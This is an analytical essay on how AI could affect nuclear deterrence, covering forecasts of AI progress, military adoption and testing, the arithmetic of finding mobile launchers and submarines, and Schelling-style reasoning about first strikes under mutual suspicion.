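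The parts of the 2018 paper that rest on the nature of nuclear war have lasted better. There is still no nuclear exchange for software to learn from, and a mobile launcher can still drive away while a missile is in flight. Geist and Lohn expected machine learning to remain easy to trick for years, and Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that the most advanced models are still easy to trick. An old study can remain useful if readers separate its claims about software from its claims about physics and strategy.

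### The researchers who expected to wait until 2060

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 about when AI would reach various milestones, putting each milestone to a random subset of them. To reach the milestone for mathematical research, AI would have to routinely and without help come up with and prove theorems good enough for top journals. The 31 researchers who answered that question gave a median estimate of 43.4 years, or about 2060.

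Horowitz still cited this survey in spring 2026, giving an average of about 45 years and a range of roughly 15 to 85, to show that even experts disagree about the pace of AI. The survey does support that point, but its answers were ten years old by then, and the average would soon look very wrong.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it their field's most famous open problem. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, the proof came as 17 million lines of code for a computer to check, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, by Eisenstadt and Metz,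 quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

This proof alone does not meet the survey's milestone, because a mathematician worked with the model, Riemann had supplied the problem, and one success does not show that AI can do such work routinely. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes better evidence on routine work from First Proof, an independent test that gave AI systems ten new research problems. For seven of them, at least one system produced an acceptable solution, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. People had set these problems too, so First Proof did not test whether AI could think up theorems. Even so, AI had reached much of the milestone more than thirty years before the median date.

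Newer forecasts also predicted milestones too late. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. VentureBeat reported that they expected it to take 22 years for AI to prove publishable theorems and 27 to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem like the Riemann hypothesis. The estimate for theorems had moved about 15 years closer since 2016, but the Riemann hypothesis was still proved about 24 years before the estimate for famous problems.

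Even predictions a few months old could mislead. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a related result. The mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that none of Claude's approaches offered a path to proving the hypothesis itself. He may have been right about those approaches, but anyone who took his remark as a forecast for AI was wrong within four months. In October, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

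The 2016 survey's forecasts were wrong about the order of events as well as the dates. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker within about six years, but robots were still much slower in 2022. They expected AI to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, around the same time as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Analysts should therefore be wary of assuming that AI will become able to do military tasks in order of how difficult people find them. The forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the answer rose from 45 years to 122.

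Forecasts of military AI may be wrong by a different amount, or even in a different direction. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof and a developer can let a model keep trying until something works. A program that looks for missile launchers depends on when satellites pass overhead and on what clouds and decoys hide, and its developers may never learn which launchers it missed. Launcher crews also change their habits to avoid detection. The Riemann proof is therefore weak evidence about how well AI can find launchers, and weaker still about whether it would give a president good advice. It is better evidence about military work that developers can check quickly and cheaply, such as finding flaws in computer code.

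### Why the best public model is a poor guide

AI is advancing quickly, but armed forces buy and approve equipment slowly. For this reason, the assumption at Geist and Lohn's first workshop was that future combat systems would resemble those already in development. Nuclear command systems can change even more slowly. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that a system coordinating American nuclear forces ran on a 1970s computer and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force didn't replace the disks until 2019.

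Nuclear-armed states have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. Horowitz writes that the difficulty of fully validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. The Federation of American Scientists says that nuclear uses will probably need specialised versions of AI, often on networks cut off from the internet, and that these will have to be much more reliable than ordinary software.

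Suppose a state fixes the design of a warning program in 2026, approves it in 2031 and uses it until 2046. An analyst who judges the program in 2040 by that year's best public model will credit it with abilities it lacks. She may also underestimate its weaknesses, because a rival could use the models of 2040 to search for signals that fool software from 2026. Geist and Lohn note that an attacker can manipulate a system's inputs without access to the system itself. Slow approval keeps untested software out of a nuclear command post, but it can also leave old software vulnerable to newer attacks.

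The delay also varies with the task. A program that sorts satellite images can enter service much sooner than one that carries launch orders. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy to bring AI into use faster across the department. Horowitz expects friction between political leaders who want AI quickly and officers who distrust unproven tools. Companies also have unreleased models, so the best public model can be less capable than the best existing one but still more capable than what a nuclear force uses. An analyst needs separate estimates of what the technology can do, what a state has bought and what its officers use.

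### When people stop calling it AI

Comparisons over time are harder because the meaning of "AI" keeps changing. Researchers once thought that a computer able to beat people at chess would be intelligent. After one did, people called it programming, and Horowitz says the same happened with Go. Reserving the term "AI" for what computers cannot yet do is known as the AI effect.

The effect can hide a long history of automation. In the late 1980s the United States worked on the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which Geist and Lohn describe as an attempt to turn reconnaissance data into plans for nuclear attacks on Soviet mobile launchers. It used expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Such programs counted as AI at the time, but many people would now call them planning software. An official could leave one out of a list of AI systems without meaning to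 deceive anyone. If each generation of software stops being called AI once it becomes familiar, the list could stay the same length for decades while machines take over more of the work.

Horowitz tries to avoid this problem by discussing only algorithms built for a specific task, leaving out AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own programs to solve new problems. But coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, already do some of this, and Rendall and colleagues describe these agents as crucial to AI engineering. A military could soon use one general model for tasks that Horowitz assigns to separate tools. Describing what the software does, for example that it compares radar and satellite signals and estimates the chance of an attack, is safer because the description will still make sense when the labels for AI change.

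### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

How dangerous a tool is depends partly on how well its users understand it. Horowitz expects operators to trust a new tool too much at first and too little later. This expectation comes from a three-stage model that compares how effective people believe a technology is with how effective it actually is.

New technology often produces overconfidence. This may do little harm if armed forces become disappointed with the technology and never put it into service. If they do deploy it, automation bias can set in. In 2003 American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft after relying too much on a system that had misidentified the aircraft. In nuclear warning, the likely error at this stage is for an officer to accept a false alarm as real. Leaders might also take risks in a crisis because they overrate their ability to find enemy forces. Horowitz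 considers this stage of overconfidence the most dangerous for strategic stability.

Accidents and disappointments can then produce distrust, even while the technology improves. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready for use. In a more recent survey, soldiers who needed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical abilities. At this stage, the likely error is the reverse of the earlier one, with officers ignoring correct warnings from software or a government refusing to install it.

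With enough experience, users reach what Horowitz calls calibration, when their expectations match the tool's real performance. They still make mistakes, but they are least likely to trust the tool too much or too little. Participants in the RAND workshops similarly agreed in 2017 that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible. Their agreement gives the model some support, though both rest on judgement rather than measurement.

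Horowitz calls the model notional, and his graph illustrates the idea without plotting data. He notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype. People in the same organisation can also be at different stages, since those who know only a little about AI tend to be the most overconfident. An accident might lead an armed force to give up on a useful tool. He also suggests that a little too much distrust could be helpful in missile warning, because officers would then check the machine.

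Nuclear warning officers may also lack the experience they need to calibrate their trust in AI. Drivers learn every day whether their navigation software is right, but a warning officer can serve for a whole career without seeing a nuclear attack. Frequent updates would make this harder, because much of what she had learned about one version of a system might not apply to the next.

The model deals mainly with mistakes that come from misplaced trust, but well-calibrated trust does not guarantee stability. A tracking system that works exactly as well as its users believe could still threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell which stage a state has reached.

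### What testing cannot settle

To test an early-warning system before it is used, engineers have to rely heavily on simulated attacks. If they train and test a program with the same simulator, a high score may show only that the program has learned how the simulator behaves. Simulation can also miss faults that its designers did not anticipate. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is usually attributed to sunlight reflecting off clouds, and a simulator would not have revealed that fault if its designers had not thought of the reflection.

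Real operation gives better evidence, but only slowly. Suppose a program falsely reports a large attack at a constant average rate of *r* times a year. The chance that it runs for *n* years without a false alarm is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a century, engineers would need about 300 years without a false alarm. They could simulate 300 years in a few days, but the results would be good evidence only to the extent that the simulated sensors, weather and enemies resembled real ones.

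Geist and Lohn point out that deception makes testing harder, because testers cannot imagine every trick an enemy might try. They add that all military systems face this problem, and that people, like the software, have no experience of nuclear war to learn from. A fair test would therefore compare officers using the software with officers working without it, without expecting either group to be perfect.

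An average score can also hide a serious weakness. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A test might contain 990 ordinary launches and ten attacks in which the enemy jams the sensors. A program that got every ordinary launch right and missed all ten attacks would score 99 per cent.

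A test result also applies only to the version that engineers tested. An update may fix one fault and introduce another, and even an unchanged program can perform worse as sensors age or rivals deploy new missiles. A state must choose between keeping an older, thoroughly tested program and installing a newer one that it knows less about. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing each use separately for false alarms, manipulation and declining performance, and including the officers as well as the software in the tests. Such tests could reveal many faults, but the state would have to repeat them after significant changes.

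### Writing assessments that age better

Analysts can make their work last longer by dating the evidence as well as the publication. Readers of Horowitz's 2026 article would judge the forecast about mathematics differently if the text said the answers came from 2016. Claims about AI also last longer when they are specific. The Federation of American Scientists advises analysts to name the nuclear function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. Analysts who do this can later revise only the part that has changed.

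Conditional forecasts help when nobody knows how fast AI will advance. Horowitz argues that accidents may become less likely if AI improves quickly, because the tools will be more reliable, and also if it improves slowly, because armed forces will not use them. He sees the greatest danger in between, when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy software that still has serious faults. For surveillance, by contrast, he expects faster progress to put more hidden forces at risk. Later readers can use the part of the argument that matches the actual pace, even if the author guessed it wrongly.

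Analysts should also state what would change their forecasts. "AI is unlikely to threaten mobile launchers soon" is too vague to check. An analyst could instead write that, as of December 2026, she sees a 10 per cent chance that by 2031 some state will be able to follow most of a rival's launchers continuously for a day. She could add that she would raise this estimate if an armed force did so in an exercise against crews who were free to hide, and lower it if cheap decoys repeatedly fooled the best tracking software. Since states may keep such exercises secret, she should also name signs that outsiders could see, such as a rival suddenly changing how it moves its launchers.

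Analysts can check old forecasts to judge how far to trust new ones. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that the experts they surveyed expected AI to reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years, which would let others check the experts' reliability. That ten-year period ended in 2026.

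## Calculating whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces

Some of the facts that determine whether an attacker could find hidden nuclear forces are public. A truck has a top speed, a missile takes minutes to arrive, and seawater blocks nearly all radio waves. Analysts can use such facts to work out what AI would have to achieve before one state could disarm another. They can then compare that requirement with what AI can do now, and repeat the comparison as AI improves.

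### The growing circle around a launcher

A missile silo is fixed in place, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to be sure of destroying it. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that mobile launchers are easy to destroy if an attacker knows their accurate, current positions, but extremely difficult to find and track for long enough to strike.

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher and then loses sight of it. If the launcher drives at speed *v*, after a time *t* it can be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*, with an area of π(*vt*)². A warhead that destroys any launcher within a distance *r* covers an area of πr². Dividing the first area by the second gives a rough minimum for the number of warheads needed to cover the circle, (*vt*/*r*)². Because the time is squared, an attacker who takes twice as long needs four times as many warheads.

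This worked example assumes that the launcher drives at 40 km/h and that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys it within 3 km, and a 475-kiloton warhead within 5 km. The distances are round figures, roughly those at which the blast would flatten ordinary houses.

| Minutes since last sighting | Radius of the circle | 100-kiloton warheads, at least | 475-kiloton warheads, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 km | 2 | 1 |
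| 10 | 6.7 km | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 13.3 km | 20 | 8 |
| 30 | 20 km | 45 | 16 |
| 60 | 40 km | 178 | 64 |

An attacker who wants to cover the whole circle needs more warheads than this, because round blast areas leave gaps unless they overlap. Covering every point of the ten-minute circle would take eight of the smaller warheads or four of the larger. But a launcher that has to stay on roads cannot reach every point, so an attacker with a good map could leave some of the circle uncovered.

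Geist and Lohn published results from a more detailed RAND model that accounts for limits in sensing and image processing, as well as the speed and lethal radius of weapons. In the model, with a flight time of ten minutes, covering one launcher takes three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads. Both figures fall between the simple minimum and the number needed for full coverage, so geometry alone accounts for most of the result. This does not confirm the model, since assuming a different speed would have changed the simple answer. The research behind the model is unpublished, so outsiders cannot see what launcher speed RAND assumed or what probability of destruction it considered sufficient.

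At RAND's rates, attacking 100 launchers would take 300 W88 or 500 W76 warheads. The attacker would also need up-to-date locations for all 100 launchers at about the same time.

### What AI can shorten, and what it can't

AI can help most when the search is slow. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepts than its analysts can process. Suppose an analyst takes an hour to find a launcher in a batch of images, and a missile takes another ten minutes to arrive. The launcher then has 70 minutes to move. If software finds it in one minute, the launcher has only 11 minutes, and the area to attack shrinks by a factor of about 40. Winter-Levy thinks AI might reduce the area by orders of magnitude.

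After that, better software makes little difference. Eliminating the last minute of analysis would shrink the area by only another 17 per cent, because the ten-minute flight remains. Other delays are also hard to remove. Horowitz points out that the attacker has to send the location to the strike forces and then launch. If that adds five minutes to the ten-minute flight, the minimum rises from five 100-kiloton warheads to 12. The defender can force the same increase by driving at 60 km/h instead of 40.

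An attacker can reduce the flight time by firing from nearby. In the RAND model, accurate nuclear cruise missiles launched from close to the target need only one or two warheads. With flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons could become practical, which would make a threat to use them more believable, but these weapons would have to find the target themselves. If a conventional warhead destroys a launcher within 50 metres, blindly covering the area the launcher could reach in two minutes would take more than 700 warheads. One might be enough if the weapon used AI to recognise the launcher on its approach. Sending a long-range missile new target positions in flight would also help, because the area to cover would then depend on how far the launcher could have moved since the last update.

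Weapons based close to a rival's launchers are easier to see than software. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away, with verification. They also note that even a well-placed attacker would have only minutes to strike when an opportunity appeared, which would add pressure to take it.

### Decoys, trucks and garrisons

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker knows which vehicle is the launcher. If each of 100 launchers has four convincing decoys, the attacker has 500 targets and needs 2,500 W76 warheads at RAND's rate of five per target. Lalwani, drawing on work by the researcher Thomas MacDonald, lists other cheap measures, such as netting over roads. In a crisis, a state might also attack satellites to open gaps in their coverage.

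Ordinary traffic causes a similar problem. If software scans 100,000 trucks and 100 launchers and classifies 99.9 per cent of each correctly, it will find nearly all the launchers but also report about 100 trucks as launchers, so about half of its targets will be false. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) cites an official American survey of the 1991 hunt for Iraqi Scuds. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed around 20 more. Most of these, and possibly all, seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked like launchers to the sensors.

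Specialists disagree about whether AI would solve this. At one of the RAND workshops in 2017, a group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that AI could track and target a rival's launchers. A second group, which included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one program learns to make fakes that another cannot tell from the real thing. The group argued that most machine learning is inherently vulnerable to such deception, so states could use it to hide their launchers.

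Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a disarming strike is technically easiest in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison. The launchers are then fixed targets, which need far less tracking. The attacker would still have to find a few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the defender could launch. AI that tracks launchers matters mainly in a crisis, after the defender has sent them out. A state that feared a surprise attack could keep some launchers moving all the time, but this would cost money, wear out equipment and lead to more accidents.

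Finding a single launcher is also much easier than finding a whole force. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) calls the hunt an "exemplar" of advanced military technology, an achievement that, like the Manhattan Project, shows something can be done even on a small scale. A demonstration against one launcher would prove the method works, but an attacker would need it to work against every launcher at once, across a large country, while the crews tried to defeat it.

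### Searching the ocean

Missile submarines move more slowly than trucks but have far more room. Stefanick (2025) writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that American boats have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Suppose an enemy wanted to watch 30 million square kilometres with fixed sensors that can each detect a submarine within 5 km. Each sensor would cover about 79 square kilometres, so the enemy would need about 380,000 sensors. That number would rise to about 1.5 million if quieter submarines halved the detection range, or fall to about 265,000 if better software increased the range by a fifth from 5 km.

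The last figure suggests how much a modest improvement in AI might achieve. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection. He judged the improvement to be incremental and highly unlikely to threaten missile submarines in the coming decades. Stefanick also expects that better processing will not fully make up for quieter submarines. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which suggests how poorly modern submarines can hear each other.

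Software also has to decide whether a faint sound is a submarine. Stefanick explains that searching a large area may involve millions of these decisions every hour. With a million an hour and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, the searchers would have 240 false contacts a day to investigate. They could reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but then they would miss more submarines. AI can improve this trade-off but can't eliminate it, because the ocean is noisy and sound changes as it travels through the water.

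A moving submarine can also move into water that the enemy has already searched. The standard formula for random search gives the chance of finding it within time *t* as 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time needed to sweep the area once. If one sweep takes ten days, the chance is 63 per cent after ten days and 95 per cent after thirty, but it never reaches 100 per cent.

Detecting a submarine is only the first step in finding it. According to Finabel (2026), the American network of seabed microphones could at best place a submarine within a radius of about 97 km, an area roughly the size of Belgium. If a search aircraft took a day to arrive, a submarine moving at 9 km/h could be more than 200 km from where it started, so here too the area the attacker must search grows with time.

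Small underwater drones could in principle follow submarines for long periods, but Horowitz doubts they could in practice. They have little room for batteries, must stay quiet, and cannot easily report what they hear. Radio barely works underwater, and a drone that surfaces to transmit may lose its target. Stefanick describes the same difficulty for a tag attached to a submarine's hull, because a sound or laser signal strong enough for the attacker to pick up would also be strong enough for the defender to notice and silence. Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, can find quieter submarines, but a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine.

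Geography makes some submarines easier to find. Chinese and Russian boats leave from ports near American allies, and an enemy can watch the narrow passages they would use to reach the open ocean. Horowitz thinks even watching these passages would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. The boats can also stay close to home, where mines, aircraft, attack submarines and listening devices can protect them. Stefanick argues that new technology will help these defenders more than the attackers, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast.

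Attack submarines are the best hunters of missile submarines, but they are scarce. Stefanick counts 96 American attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022. Trailing one missile submarine occupies at least one attack submarine, and in a war the navy would also want its attack submarines to sink ships, strike targets on land and protect supplies.

### Why finding most of them is not enough

An attacker that hopes to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly all of its opponent's nuclear forces. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance against each of 100 launchers, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent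 against each one. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one that survived could do enormous damage.

In reality the outcomes would not be independent. A single flaw in the attacker's software, if the defender had discovered it, might cause the attacker to miss many launchers, while software without such a flaw might find them all. Shared causes therefore make both complete success and complete failure more likely than in the simple calculation. The attacker would struggle to know which to expect because it cannot rehearse the attack against the real force.

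### Large and small arsenals

The same success rate leaves a large arsenal with more surviving warheads than a small one. Suppose an attack destroys each warhead with a probability of 95 per cent, and the attacker has to hit every warhead separately. A state with 1,000 warheads would have about 50 left, while a state with 20 would have one left on average and a 36 per cent chance of having none. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, notes that tens or low hundreds of nuclear weapons could do enough damage to destroy a society. (MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is a common name for mutual vulnerability.) The state with 1,000 warheads could therefore still inflict a catastrophe with the 50 or so it had left.

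Small arsenals have other weaknesses. An attacker can assign more sensors and weapons to each target, and a small country has fewer places to hide a launcher. A state with one submarine at sea loses its whole hidden force if the enemy finds that boat. If the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of finding any one boat, independently of the others, its chance of finding all the boats in a force of ten is one in ten billion.

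Missile defence adds to the difference. Pimpale puts the American force at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If their misses were independent, four interceptors fired at one warhead would stop it about 96 per cent of the time, so 44 would be enough for 11 warheads. That might matter against a small arsenal with few surviving warheads, but 50 surviving warheads would overwhelm the defence.

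A small force may still deter an attack. Loss argues that even one surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage. A chapter in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an "optimistic" school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect, because leaders fear even a small chance of retaliation. On that view, few leaders would attack with a 36 per cent chance of avoiding retaliation, because they would also have a 64 per cent chance of losing at least one city.

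Geist and Lohn observe that the United States wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, and that Russia and China fear the same technology could eventually threaten them too.

### Which numbers are secret

The method needs fewer secrets than others, but it still needs some.

| Input | Can outsiders find it out? | Can AI change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher speed and roads | Mostly, from public images and maps | Hardly |
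| Flight time of the weapon | Roughly, from its speed and base | Hardly |
| Delay between sighting and launch | No | Greatly, especially the time spent on analysis |
| How often sensors see each launcher | Partly, since satellite orbits are visible but other sources are not | Somewhat, by directing sensors better |
| Ability to tell launchers from decoys | No | Yes, for both the hider and the seeker |
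| Range at which sonar detects a submarine | No | Somewhat, through better processing |
| Number of submarines at sea | Partly | No |

Analysts can calculate what a real attack would need to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed, because most of the inputs that AI could change a great deal are secret. Under the earlier assumptions, one 100-kiloton warhead is enough to destroy a launcher only if the attacker's last update on its location comes no more than four and a half minutes before the explosion. Anyone who says that AI has made a force of launchers vulnerable to one such warhead each should be able to explain how the attacker would meet that limit for every launcher, or why the launchers would be slower or easier to destroy than assumed.

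### Is hiding still possible?

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming harder to hide. Lieber and Press argue that advances in computing have made missiles more accurate, which makes hardened silos less safe, and have improved sensors, which makes concealment harder. They conclude that nuclear deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

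Glaser introduces a collection of articles that tested this idea against launchers, submarines, command systems and missile defence. Overall, he judges that American prospects for limiting the damage from a major power's retaliation are "poor and declining". The disagreement is partly about what to measure. If new sensors let an attacker destroy 90 per cent of a 1,000-warhead arsenal instead of 50 per cent, the arsenal has become much more vulnerable, as Lieber and Press say. But 100 warheads survive, enough to cause the catastrophe Glaser has in mind. For a 20-warhead arsenal, the same change is far more serious, because the expected number of survivors falls from ten to two.

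Analysts also differ over how well defenders will respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect each side to keep answering the other's moves, and stress that a defender with inferior AI can still use nets, decoys and faster trucks. They accept that a defender could be vulnerable for a time, as the Soviet Union was when the US Navy was good at tracking its submarines. Horowitz thinks that so many things could go wrong with an attack that a leader would hesitate, though he makes an exception for a true surprise attack, the case in which Pimpale considers a strike most feasible.

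Pimpale's scenario, set in the 2030s, also assumes that AI makes military research and production much cheaper. The attacker would not need perfect tracking, because thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit would stop the missiles that survived. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could achieve this in two to five years, improving its weapons faster than the defender could respond. The scenario gives a good reason to look beyond whether today's software can find a launcher. But it relies on an enormous construction programme, much of it visible from the ground, and the defender could spend those years building more missiles and decoys.

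Faster research could also make the submarine forecasts wrong. OpenAI has published a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. A decade at that pace would bring a century's worth of progress, while a submarine takes years to build and serves for decades. Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years depends on sensing and protection improving at similar speeds on both sides. AI might find a signal that nobody has thought to look for, though it could not change how sound travels through water. An attacker would still have to build the sensors and place them across the ocean, where rivals could find and sabotage them.

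How much certainty an attacker needs also depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. In peacetime, a strike that would probably leave 50 enemy warheads is a disastrous choice. Loss points out that a leader who believes an enemy attack is imminent may see it differently, because the alternative is to face the whole arsenal. AI that falls far short of enabling a disarming strike could then seem good enough to use.

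## Why one state's fears depend on what it thinks the other believes

Leaders will never have seen a tracking system tried against a whole enemy force, so they can only estimate whether it is good enough to use in a crisis. Their rival makes its own estimate, and each side has to guess the other's. A state can therefore fear an attack that its rival could not carry out successfully.

### A tracking system that may or may not work

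Suppose State A has built AI software to find State B's mobile launchers. B's belief about whether the software can find them is a first-order belief, while its belief about how much A trusts the software is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what someone else believes. B's engineers may have fooled similar software in secret trials and concluded that their launchers are safe. B still has reason to fear an attack if it thinks A trusts the software, because A will act on what A believes.

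The danger depends on whether the software works and whether B believes that it does.

| | B believes it works | B does not believe it works |
|---|---|---|
| **It works** | B may scatter its launchers, adopt launch on warning or fire early in a crisis. A may win concessions without attacking. | B takes no precautions, so an attack by A has its best chance. B may also stand firm when A expects it to give way. |
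| **It does not work** | B takes the same dangerous precautions against a threat that does not exist. | Little changes, unless A trusts the software and attacks or makes threats because of it. |

State A may benefit from B's fear of its targeting software even if the software is useless. Geist and Lohn point out that the ability to target a rival's launchers is politically useful without being used, since a rival who suspects it exists may back down. A therefore has a motive to exaggerate. But if the software works, A may hide it to stop B from countering it, so B learns little from A's boasts or silence.

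Geist and Lohn also suggest that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. One reason is that it gives B more to gain by hurrying. If the software is useless, B can wait, because its launchers will survive. If the software is so good that A would destroy the launchers as soon as they prepared to fire, hurrying would not save them. In between, B can still use its launchers now but might lose them within the hour. This is a good reason to worry about B firing early, but the argument is weaker for a deliberate attack by A, which would be more tempting with a system that works.

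Whose overconfidence in an AI system is more dangerous depends on what the system does. Geist and Lohn worry mainly that a rival will overrate tracking software, but they think it is worse for the owner of a decision-support system to overrate it. They also describe an attacker who thinks it has found a pattern of launches and flight paths that the defender's software will classify as safe. If the attacker is wrong, it will start a war in the false belief that it can escape retaliation.

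### Schelling's burglar and the decision to strike

The classic account of this problem is in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot and is about to fire in self-defence. Each can have a reason to shoot even though neither wanted to.

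A simple rule describes the choice for a state that cares only about its losses and loses nothing if neither side attacks. If *p* is the probability that its rival will attack if it waits, it strikes first when

*p* × (loss from being struck first) > (loss from striking first).

Suppose State A puts the loss from being struck first at 100 and the loss from striking first at 80, mostly from B's retaliation. It strikes only if *p* is above 80/100, or 0.8. Now suppose A's leaders come to believe that their tracking software would let them destroy most of B's launchers, which would cut the loss from striking first to 40 and the threshold to 0.4. Leaders who think an attack is 50 per cent likely would have waited before but would now strike. This is true even if the software does not work, as long as A's leaders believe it does.

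The same rule shows why second-strike capability matters. If B's retaliation would raise A's loss from striking first to at least 100, the threshold is 1 or higher, and no fear of attack could justify a first strike.

Schelling's own condition is more general and compares two mistakes: attacking a rival who was not going to attack, and failing to attack one who was. A state waits as long as *p*/(1 − *p*) is less than the loss from the first mistake divided by the loss from the second. In the example, the loss from attacking needlessly is 80, and the extra loss from waiting when an attack is coming is 20, the difference between 100 and 80. The ratio of 4 again gives a threshold of 0.8. With tracking, the losses are 40 and 60, and the threshold is 0.4. The simpler rule works here because it assumes that striking first brings the same loss whatever the rival was planning.

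A lower threshold also makes ambiguous warnings more dangerous. A's sensors might pick up a signal that is 20 times as likely during an attack as at other times. If A's leaders had put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent beforehand, the signal should raise it to about 17 per cent, and they would wait under either threshold. In a crisis they might start at 10 per cent, and the same signal would raise that to 69 per cent. They would still wait with a threshold of 0.8, but they would strike with a threshold of 0.4.

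### How fear spreads, and when it stops

State B can reason the same way. Suppose it knows A's threshold but has no idea how likely A thinks an attack is, so it treats every figure from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If A's threshold is 0.8, B sees a 20 per cent chance that A will strike. If the threshold is 0.4, B sees a 60 per cent chance, three times as high, even though it has learned nothing new about whether A wants a war.

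B's next move depends on its own threshold. If that is also 0.8, B still waits. But A's tracking may have changed B's losses too. Suppose B now puts the loss from being struck first at 160 and the loss from striking first at 80. The first figure is higher because B would also lose its means of retaliating. B's threshold is then 0.5, and it strikes because 60 per cent exceeds that. If A foresees this, it has a reason to strike even sooner.

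Further rounds of "he thinks we think" do not necessarily add to the danger. Schelling considered a formula for combining these suspicions, in which a 10 per cent chance at each level that suspicion would lead to an attack gives a total of 27 per cent for three levels and 65 per cent for ten. He rejected the approach because each figure is a separate guess, and nothing determines what the next one should be.

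He then tried a game in which each player has some basic chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident, and both players know these chances. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. With these values, a player should attack if the other's basic chance is above 0.5. If both chances are 0.2, both players wait, and their fear of each other's fear adds nothing to the risk. If one player's chance is 0.8, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first player, knowing this, attacks too. When players calculate and know the basic chances, fear of each other's fear either makes no difference or makes war certain, rather than raising the risk gradually.

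Fear can build up when people act from nerves. A burglar who sees a householder's hand shake becomes more frightened, which frightens the householder further. Schelling found that states that act on calculation can behave in much the same way if their warning systems are imperfect. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber or dismiss a real bomber as a seagull, and with the same equipment, reducing one error increases the other. A state that is more afraid of attack will usually accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer bombers. It is then more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to make the same choice.

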